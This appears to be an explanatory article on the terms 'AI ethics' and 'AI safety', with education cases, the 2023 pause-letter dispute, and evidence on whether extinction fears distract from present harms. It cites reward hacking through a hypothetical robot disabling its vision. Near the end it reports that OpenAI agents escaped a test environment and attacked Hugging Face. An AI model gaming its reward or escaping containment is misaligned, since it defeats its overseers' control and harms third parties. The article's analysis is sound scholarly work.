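# AI Ethics and AI Safety as Names for the Harms of Deployed AI, with Cases from Education

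## What "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean, and the complaint from education

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" name two fields of research and advocacy concerned with what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. People in AI ethics study how AI systems affect individuals and groups, mainly through discrimination, loss of privacy, decisions that nobody has to answer for, and shifts in who holds power. AI safety, as many of its researchers use the term, is the effort to keep highly capable AI systems from causing severe harm. Such harm might come from misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse (someone uses it to do damage) or loss of control (people can no longer correct it or switch it off).

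AI ethics and AI safety grew up in different communities, but outsiders often take the names for synonyms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a November 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI, admitted that he had believed this himself only months earlier.

Selwyn (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Education* that people discuss the faults of AI in loosely defined terms of ethics and safety, while deployed systems, those already in use on real people, harm students. Whether this complaint is fair depends partly on how loose the terms are, and one is much looser than the other.

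### What each field works on, and where it came from

Someone working in AI ethics might ask whether a hiring program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, or how a person can contest a loan refusal made by software. Someone working in AI safety might look for training methods that make a system do what its designers meant rather than what they literally specified. Others in AI safety study how people can supervise a system whose answers they cannot check, or test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

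To sort conference papers, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, define AI ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. They define AI safety as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They call the outlook of AI ethics sociotechnical, meaning that harm comes from the setting in which people build and use a system, not just from the model. For example, a face-recognition program that excludes nobody in a laboratory can shut a child out of school when it is installed at the gate and the guard trusts it.

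Both fields have older roots in technology ethics and safety engineering, but *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates their consolidation to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI to practical use. AI safety drew on writing about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treated such a machine as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. As Häggström summarises the reasoning, intelligence does not determine goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with nearly any goal. People who stood in its way would be in danger, even though no one had designed it to hurt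 them.

*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits a single paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), with turning these philosophical worries into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper covers accidents, meaning cases where designers have an objective in mind but the system they build produces harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

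- It might knock over a vase because going round the vase takes longer (a negative side effect).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers but not lost phones, and it cannot ask a person about every object it finds (the problem of scalable oversight).
- While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
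- Habits that served it well in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation and that ordinary machine learning offered plenty to work on. They wrote that they "strongly support" work on privacy and fairness, but set it aside as a different class of problem. The division of labour between AI ethics and AI safety is already visible there, without any hostility.

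AI ethics gathered momentum from studies of products on the market. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a facial photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of two standard collections of test photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new collection balanced by skin type and gender. The programs' highest error rate on the new collection was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

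A year later, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white ones. The program predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how sick they were, and less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care. Correcting for this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

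The health program is a standard example in AI ethics, but it also fits the 2016 definition of an accident fairly well. Its designers wanted to find the patients in greatest need, but they gave the program a convenient stand-in for need, and it passed over sick people, which they presumably did not expect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) similarly matches three of the 2016 problems to failures of systems in real use. The two fields therefore overlap in the faults they cover, and a researcher's choice of label often reflects their training and colleagues as much as the fault itself.

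### Four meanings of "safety"

"Safety" is the looser of the two labels. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus in practice on what makes a topic part of the field. They distinguish a broad sense, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from a narrow sense, which centres on catastrophes from future systems. Bias, misinformation and loss of privacy belong to AI safety in the broad sense but mostly fall outside it in the narrow one.

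Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their evidence on definitions and mission statements, not a survey. They find that researchers tend to define their field broadly but use the narrow sense when choosing what to work on. Sometimes both senses appear in one text. For example, the Wikipedia article on AI safety, as they quote it, defines the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it focuses particularly on existential risk.

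They would like the broad sense of "AI safety" to win, but they say that even then it would not cover all of AI ethics. Even if a machine never made another mistake, there would still be questions of legitimacy and justice: who has the right to hand it a decision, and what its owners owe the people it has already hurt.

The narrow sense of "safety" matters in practice because AI companies have written it into the frameworks that commit them to act when a model becomes too dangerous. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks focus on the same risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most do not list discrimination as a reason to act, but the chipmaker Nvidia's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the AI company Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The International AI Safety Report, an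 expert review written to inform governments, covers a wider range of risks, which it groups into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Someone who reads both a company's framework and the report may not notice that "safety" covers more in the report.

Schools also use "safety" in two other senses, both older than AI. In Britain, it mainly means safeguarding, the school's duty to protect children from harm such as abuse, neglect or exploitation. Elsewhere, especially in the United States, it is just as likely to mean physical security, such as locked doors, cameras and weapons checks. A firm that sells software to scan pupils' messages for signs of self-harm, or to look for guns in camera footage, can honestly call it a safety product. But the firm is using AI to protect pupils from other dangers, whereas AI safety researchers, in both the narrow and the broad sense, want to protect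 people from harm caused by AI. A safety product can still mistake a joke for a threat or open more private messages than it should. A buyer who reads "AI safety" in the brochure could easily assume that somebody had checked for such problems.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" do not mark the border

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued against the popular habit of assigning the near term to AI ethics and the long term to AI safety. The near-term concerns are immediate challenges such as privacy and algorithmic bias, while the long-term concerns are about the less certain prospect of AI with broad superhuman capabilities. Each set of concerns appears to have its own community of researchers, but the paper called it a mistake to see the two as disconnected. Policies and collaborations set up for today's systems could significantly affect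 what happens later, and researchers who study today's systems could use the forecasting done by those who look further ahead.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) still sorts researchers, "for the sake of convenience," into a community focused on immediate impacts and another concerned with existential threats.

Häggström, a mathematician, proposes dropping the term "long-term" for the risks of powerful AI because forecasts have shortened. In 2020 the most thorough forecast of when AI would become powerful enough to transform civilisation had a median three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to single-digit years. He argues that the term invites confusion when leading experts think such AI may arrive within the decade. He says openly that his sympathies are with the safety side, but readers can accept his point about the term without sharing his fears.

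A deeper problem is that the phrase combines several contrasts. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four: whether research concerns current or much more advanced systems, whether it concerns immediate or distant effects, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These contrasts don't always line up. A system in use today may have consequences that last for decades, and the paper's example is injustices that current algorithms could make irreversible. The same can happen in a school. A program that wrongly keeps a fifteen-year-old out of a mathematics course is a current system with a certain and immediate effect, and the pupil may still be living with the result at fifty.

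The shorthand also leads people to misunderstand what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom had never said it would come soon. The two disagreed about how important and tractable the problem was to work on now, but the talk of near and far obscured this. The same talk contributes to a public dispute over whether fear of extinction distracts from present harm.

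### A vocabulary for harm

Harms can also be defined by what people experience. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines them as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world." On this definition, a flaw in a program becomes a harm only when someone suffers its effects.

Even people who write about AI for a living miss the distinction between risk and harm. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) reserve "harm" for damage or loss that has already occurred. They point to a Microsoft classification that lists "inadequate fail-safes" among the harms of AI, though a missing fail-safe hurts no one until something fails.

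Shelby and colleagues built their own classification by collecting 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research, recording every description of harm they found, and grouping the descriptions into five classes. The school examples in the table are invented.

| Class of harm | What it covers | An invented school example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group, or leaves the group out | For a careers lesson, an image generator draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman |
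| Allocative | A system distributes opportunities, resources or information unfairly | A program that ranks applicants for an advanced class marks down children from primary schools that have rarely sent anyone |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups of people than for others | A reading tutor that listens to children mishears those with a strong regional accent, who have to repeat each sentence |
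| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or takes away someone's privacy, control or well-being | A homework app shows teachers that a girl types at three in the morning, and a teacher asks her in front of the class about trouble at home |
| Societal | A system does damage on the scale of a whole society, for instance to its culture, politics, economy or environment | All the schools in a country buy one essay-marking program, and within a few years teachers teach only the kind of essay it rewards |

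The classes overlap. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80 per cent of the articles they reviewed, and one harm can lead to another. If the school with the reading tutor also uses the tutor's scores to decide who joins the top group, some children for whom the tutor was only a nuisance could lose the chance to join.

Replacing two loose terms with five more precise ones is probably an improvement, but people can still overlook harms. The collection relies heavily on academic work and on European and North American worldviews, and it omits much of what affected communities have said for themselves. Shelby and colleagues warn that any such list can divert attention from harms that are not on it.

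### What Selwyn claims

Selwyn, who has written about digital education since the mid-1990s, published the article in a Nordic education journal after a year of alarm over ChatGPT. Schools and universities had banned the chatbot, hurriedly rewritten assignments and bought software marketed as able to detect machine-written text. He asked for a slower and calmer discussion, organised around four concerns: that data represent classrooms poorly, that AI systems harm minoritised students, that schools change how they work to suit these systems, and that AI does a great deal of environmental harm.

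Selwyn mentions the two labels at the start of his second concern, after describing the gaps, omissions and errors that arise when people turn complicated social life into numbers. He writes that there is a recent trend to acknowledge such issues in "loosely-defined terms of 'AI ethics' and 'AI ..." He contrasts this with a growing recognition of "real-life harms and violence", which he defines as Shelby and colleagues do. In his examples, automated grading gives higher marks to privileged students who resemble past high achievers, and voice recognition wrongly flags people with non-native accents for cheating in language tests. Facial recognition in American schools fails to recognise students of colour, and eye-tracking software treats a steady gaze as a sign of attention, which disadvantages disabled and neurodiverse students.

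He counts the first two as allocative harms and the other two as quality-of-service harms. He then adds representational harms, where crude categories misrepresent who students are, and interpersonal harms, such as software that lets teachers watch what students do on their laptops at home. He does not name societal harm, but his later pages on the electricity and water AI uses and the waste it produces would fit that category, since environmental damage is a societal harm in the taxonomy.

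That is a thin basis for a large argument, since Selwyn names nobody who uses the terms loosely and defines neither term. He also doesn't object to the word "safe" itself. Near the end he quotes with approval American federal guidance that AI in schools "must be safe and effective for students". The guidance also calls for data privacy, protection against discrimination, notice and explanation, and a human being to turn to when something goes wrong. He seems to object to the vague label when it is used without such details.

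Still, the complaint is worth taking seriously. It contains three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that people talk about "AI ethics" and "AI safety" without settling what they mean. Selwyn says this outright, and outside education, Pownall and Kanayama write that people often use the two terms interchangeably, along with "AI governance". Theirs is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the shifting senses of "safety" make it easy to believe.

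He also claims that the looseness of these labels leaves harms to students without a name. He implies this with the word "However", which contrasts vague acknowledgement with recognition of real harm. His own examples weaken the claim somewhat, because in each one somebody had noticed the harm and described it in plain words before he cited it. The labels may still have hidden the harm from the people who buy the software or write the rules, which would be a more limited claim and perhaps a more important one.

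The remaining claim is that people would respond differently to the harms if they named them. Selwyn only suggests this. He urges educators to point to the harms as part of taking charge of the debate, but he does not trace any case in which naming a harm led to a remedy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries influence which research gets priority and which experts politicians listen to, so a narrow definition can indirectly leave some harms unattended. Pownall and Kanayama think that talk of future risk lets companies avoid answering for damage they have already done. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by measurement. It is also possible that schools and governments act when a court, a regulator or an angry public forces them to, whatever the problem is called. A loose term might even help by giving more people a shared cause.

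Cases in which AI systems affected actual students can help decide between these possibilities if we ask the same four questions of each. The first is what happened and to whom, because without particular students and particular losses there is only a risk to discuss. The second is who called it what. Officials, vendors, journalists and the students themselves may all have used different words, and if none of them spoke of ethics or safety, those labels can hardly have concealed anything. The third is what the label led people to check. A school that buys a product as child protection may ask how many dangers it catches and never count the pupils it flags by mistake. The fourth is whether a remedy, if there was one, came from a better name for the harm or from something else, such as a lawsuit, a published error rate or street protests.

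## The 2023 open letter for a pause, and whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter set off the best-known quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Critics argued that fear of what AI might become was drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting. Unlike Selwyn's complaint, this distraction argument is aimed only at AI safety in the narrow sense, and above all at talk of extinction.

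### The letter, the reply and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep improving their existing systems. The signatories also asked lawmakers for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

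By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed. They included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry's claims. Häggström also signed, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near- and long-term concerns.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The nearest passage is a series of questions, including whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Other questions in the passage are about propaganda and the loss of jobs. The main text does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy.

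The letter opens by claiming that AI systems able to compete with humans pose profound risks, and the first work it cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of ever-larger language models. The title compares such a model to a parrot because it strings likely words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the risks of "powerful digital minds" were hypothetical and that talk of them was "fearmongering and AI hype". They attributed the focus on these risks to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm.

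Gebru and colleagues said the letter did not address three kinds of harm: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading oppression and degrading public information, and power was becoming more concentrated. They also thought the letter's language was harmful, because people who believe ChatGPT has a mind trust its answers too readily and blame the machine for what its makers did. They wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and the workers who filter disturbing output.

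The reply is strongest on responsibility. A letter about an "out-of-control race" can make the race sound as if no one is responsible for it, when it consists of decisions that particular companies make for profit. The reply is weaker in claiming that the letter addressed *none* of the ongoing harms, since the signatories had asked about machine-made propaganda and proposed watermarks and liability. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, and with its statement that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Neither text mentions schools or students.

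Other objections were more practical. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply and had previously overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. It also relayed a report that some signatures were forged, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute (2023) answered that pranksters had added names before it was ready to publish the letter widely, and that signatories did not have to agree with every word.

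On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and two men whose companies the pause would have affected, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

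This made agreement harder. The March letter had listed measures, some of which the critics supported, but the May statement listed none, so a reader could only accept or reject the priority. The heads of leading AI companies also backed the warning, which made the critics more suspicious of it. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, quote the journal's concern that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

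### The distraction argument, step by step

The critics rarely set their argument out in full, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. AI systems already in use do serious harm, and people could reduce it if they gave it enough attention.
2. Attention, money and political effort are limited, so whatever goes to extinction is not available for present harms.
3. The danger of extinction is too speculative to deserve the share it gets.
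4. Therefore, people with influence over AI should turn from extinction to present harms.

Hardly anyone in AI safety denies that deployed systems do harm. The dispute is over whether attention to extinction takes attention from those harms, and whether extinction is too speculative a danger. The first question is factual, and people can study it without settling how likely extinction is. The second is mostly a judgement about the technology. If extinction is not too speculative, limited attention becomes a reason to worry *more* about it, and safety researchers can argue that present harms are the distraction. Bristow and colleagues report that some do, comparing work on algorithmic bias alone to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

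A second version of the argument is about motive. Bristow and colleagues list several ways AI companies profit from talk of extinction. It advertises their products as powerful, helps them recruit staff and attract investors, and can lead to rules so burdensome that only large firms can comply. It also lets a company appear to call for regulation while officials overlook copyright, surveillance and low pay. On this account, even a sincere academic who warns of extinction may be helping the companies.

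In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) argues that the suspicion about motive is plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He also points out that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

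This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent the fear to sell products. But the fear could still have a commercial use, and a sincere warning can distract people just as well as a cynical one. Alexander answers the claim that extinction talk is a plot, but not Bristow and colleagues' point about its effects.

### Are ethics proposals too vague to build in?

Some critics also complain in the opposite direction, that proposals from AI ethics are too vague to build into a system. An engineer told to make a hiring program fair still has to decide what it should compute. The program could invite equal shares of men and women to interview, or it could aim to make equally few mistakes about each group. These rules can select different people, and asking for fairness doesn't settle which to use.

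Bristow and colleagues list each side's grievances, but not this one. In their account, safety researchers complain that critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and resort to insults. For example, some critics call language models "spicy autocorrect" without considering what such models could do as the basis of autonomous agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps.

The charge of vagueness is often fair against a list of broad principles, but much less fair against the March 2023 reply to the open letter. A regulator can check whether a company has disclosed its training data or labelled its synthetic images. Those duties fall on the company, so nobody needs to translate them into code. AI safety has a similar problem with vagueness, since "do what people want" is no easier to program than "be fair". Bristow and colleagues note that "alignment" leaves open whether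 a system should follow people's stated goals, preferences, interests or values, and how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.

### Was there ever one community to split?

Journalists began calling the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety a schism. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, rejected the word in a July 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, a technology news site. She argued that a schism splits something that was once whole, and that the two had never been united.

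The history mostly supports Bender, and later counts of co-authorship also find the two fields largely separate. The word matters because it suggests that the two sides should reconcile. Bender saw one group telling fantasies about all-powerful machines and another documenting actual harm, and she thought that presenting them as equal halves of a debate obscured the second group's research. But two groups that were never united can still have good reasons to cooperate.

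Some critics went further and attacked the ideas from which AI safety grew. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements look forward to technology transforming human beings or carrying them into space. Effective altruists try to do the most good with the money and time available, and many came to regard AI as one of the gravest dangers. The critics hold that these overlapping communities gave artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) a special place in human history, and some trace the whole outlook back to eugenics. They conclude that these origins undermine AI safety's moral and intellectual standing.

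Bristow and colleagues report the objections that the acronym combines quite distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. They add that the critics admit they are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. To separate the issues, they borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the many conceptions of it. A person can reject the conception of AI safety in which humanity's destiny is to build superintelligence and still want to keep AI under control.

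A similar critique appears within AI safety. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and says they might risk human extinction to bring it about. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Both share the TESCREAL critics' distrust of certain beliefs about the future, but their reason is that they think extinction is a serious possibility.

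### Is the division real?

Bristow and colleagues call the idea of two opposed camps a "false binary". In the stereotypes they reject, people in AI ethics focus on social problems and regard recent AI as hype, while people in AI safety focus on technical problems and think the excitement is justified. Many people fit neither stereotype. Someone can doubt that current models are intelligent and still fear what a later one might do, or fear extinction and still think that the power of AI companies endangers democracy. There are also more than two groups. Bristow and colleagues mention security professionals, open-source developers, and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A year earlier, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) described three factions.

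The most basic difference they find is over the chance that AI could escape human control. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make this possible, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also tend to have different values, so a member of each could agree on the facts and still fund different work. Work in AI safety mostly counts everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and tries to protect as many people as possible. Work in AI ethics gives priority to the people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

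The word "false" therefore goes a little too far. Bristow and colleagues show that the labels are a poor guide to what a given person believes, but they don't show that there is nothing to disagree about. They also believe that opponents of bridge-building are a minority, though they offer no count. They withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had helped them because the subject was so sensitive.

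A third account focuses on the companies. If a few firms can release whatever they like, the public is exposed both to clumsy programs that discriminate and to capable ones that escape control. On this view, the two camps can both want things like outside scrutiny, liability and less power for the firms now, even if they disagree about the future. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who calls himself a friendly sceptic about the more futuristic worries, made a milder version of this argument in the Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023). He wrote that when critics of AI fight each other, vested interests find it easier to brush ethics aside. His example was the American senator Chris Murphy, who posted about ChatGPT, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Researchers told Murphy that he misunderstood the technology and was worrying about the wrong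 things. He complained that one critic's comments would stop people like him from joining the conversation.

The 2023 texts support this account up to a point, since both the letter and the reply say that technology leaders must not decide alone. The alliance breaks down over remedies. Someone who fears extinction may prefer a few closely supervised companies, because a race among many is harder to control, while someone who fears concentrated power may see those few companies as the problem.

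### What the experiments found

The easiest part of the distraction argument to test is its claim about limited attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present dangers, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about future catastrophe and about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs.

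The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems. Participants were much more worried about present problems than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The university's account gives no effect sizes, but a rough calculation suggests how small an effect the experiments could have detected. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had about 1,100 members. Comparing two groups of that size would usually detect a shift of an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). That is a small effect, so a large and immediate distraction would have been hard to miss.

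The result is strong evidence against the idea that fear of extinction makes people care less about discrimination. The experiments are less informative about whether these dangers compete for press and parliamentary attention, because a participant can be "very worried" about every danger, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Reading a few headlines is also quite different from seeing years of coverage.

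A message test from the same year did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times, enough for a fairly stable ranking.

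Messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did well and varied least from one wording to another. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their own breakdown it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality, a central subject of AI ethics, also did poorly, so the results are not very encouraging for that field either. Mental health ranked lower partly because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist.

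The researchers were campaigners who took extinction seriously and wanted the public to demand regulation. They concluded that talking about jobs and children was the way to achieve this. If campaigners follow that advice, fear of extinction will lead them to publicise present harms, the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. But the method only ranks messages against one another. It cannot show that the top-ranked message would get anyone to sign a petition, and three wordings are a small sample of what people might say about a theme.

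### Money, jobs and laws

When Gebru and colleagues complained of distraction, they were worried about more than public opinion. Public concern does not necessarily lead to research grants, jobs or laws, and a government can neglect a problem that most voters care about. A good test would compare grants, hiring and legislation before and after the spring of 2023 and estimate what would have happened without the letters. The existing evidence falls well short of that.

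AI safety has rich supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, as the movement's most influential donors, and both were early investors in Anthropic. Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI ethics see such money as diverted from social harms, and that people in AI safety dispute this. The answer depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with the money. If Tallinn gives because he fears extinction, his money may never have been available for a study of biased grading. One field is more likely to lose what the other gains when a university department or government fund has to divide a fixed budget.

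Far more money has since gone into election campaigns over AI. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a guide to American AI politics that the Higher Ground Institute updated in 2026, counts more than $185 million raised by AI industry committees and non-profits for that year's elections. Meta's network alone had over $110 million. The largest group favouring regulation had $20 million from Anthropic and no other disclosed donor. Less than 2 per cent of the total came from outside the industry, so anyone campaigning on bias without a company's backing had comparatively little to spend. In a New York primary, committees that favoured AI safety spent $21.3 million on a candidate who had written a state AI law, but he lost by 39 to 35 per cent.

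The evidence on jobs is thinner and harder to interpret. Bristow and colleagues write that some people suffered professionally for pointing out the harms of algorithms, often at companies that later invested heavily in AI safety. Their account is consistent with one field replacing the other, but Google had parted with both Gebru and Mitchell by early 2021, two years before the pause letter, and a company has reasons to silence an inconvenient critic whether or not it worries about extinction.

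The clearest evidence that fear of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms is that several governments responded to the alarm of 2023 by founding institutes for AI safety, not for AI ethics. The clearest counterevidence is a July 2025 vote in the United States Senate, where senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Gage describes an unusual coalition of left-wing Democrats and right-wing populists behind the vote. The measure would have blocked state protections against present harms as well as state rules for the most powerful models, so the ethics and safety camps had a common interest in removing it. Gage still describes the two camps as competing for "regulatory oxygen". Both descriptions can be true, because two groups can join to defend the power to make laws and then argue over which law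 to pass first.

### Can critics still call the danger speculative?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a supposedly secure test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Loss of control, one of the central fears in AI safety, had now happened to a leading company, so "speculative" no longer accurately describes the field as a whole.

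Extinction is still a forecast. Predicting it from the attack on Hugging Face requires assuming that later systems will be much more capable, that safeguards will keep failing, and that people will be unable to recover. The attack makes some of those assumptions easier to believe, but it cannot establish how severe the outcome would be. Critics can still reasonably dispute a high probability of extinction, but it would be a mistake to treat loss of control as equally hypothetical.

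The incident also fits the March 2023 reply, in which Gebru and colleagues insisted that responsibility lies with the people who build and deploy a system. OpenAI's agents acted in ways the company did not intend, but OpenAI had built them, set up the test and chosen the safeguards. Saying only that the agents "went rogue" would leave out the company's responsibility, which is the mistake Gebru and colleagues had warned about. Hugging Face presumably wanted to know both why the agents behaved as they did, as someone in AI safety would ask, and who should answer for it, as someone in AI ethics would.

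### The camps in autumn 2026

The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Franzen adds, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to slow development together. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on concrete safety problems, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Some of the most prominent warnings now came from people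 who worked at the leading companies or had just left them, whereas the 2023 pause letter had come from outside.

After the change, critics continued to argue that fear of extinction distracts from present harms. Gebru, who had just received the Right Livelihood Award, repeated much of her case on 1 October in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said technology leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed. Franzen was less concerned about extinction than about people using AI to oppress,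 hurt and kill one another.

Gebru's demand that companies answer to existing law is sound whether or not she is right about superintelligence. Her contrast between faulty systems and powerful ones is less convincing now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were both. They did not do what their makers intended, and they were dangerous because they were capable enough to carry out the attack.

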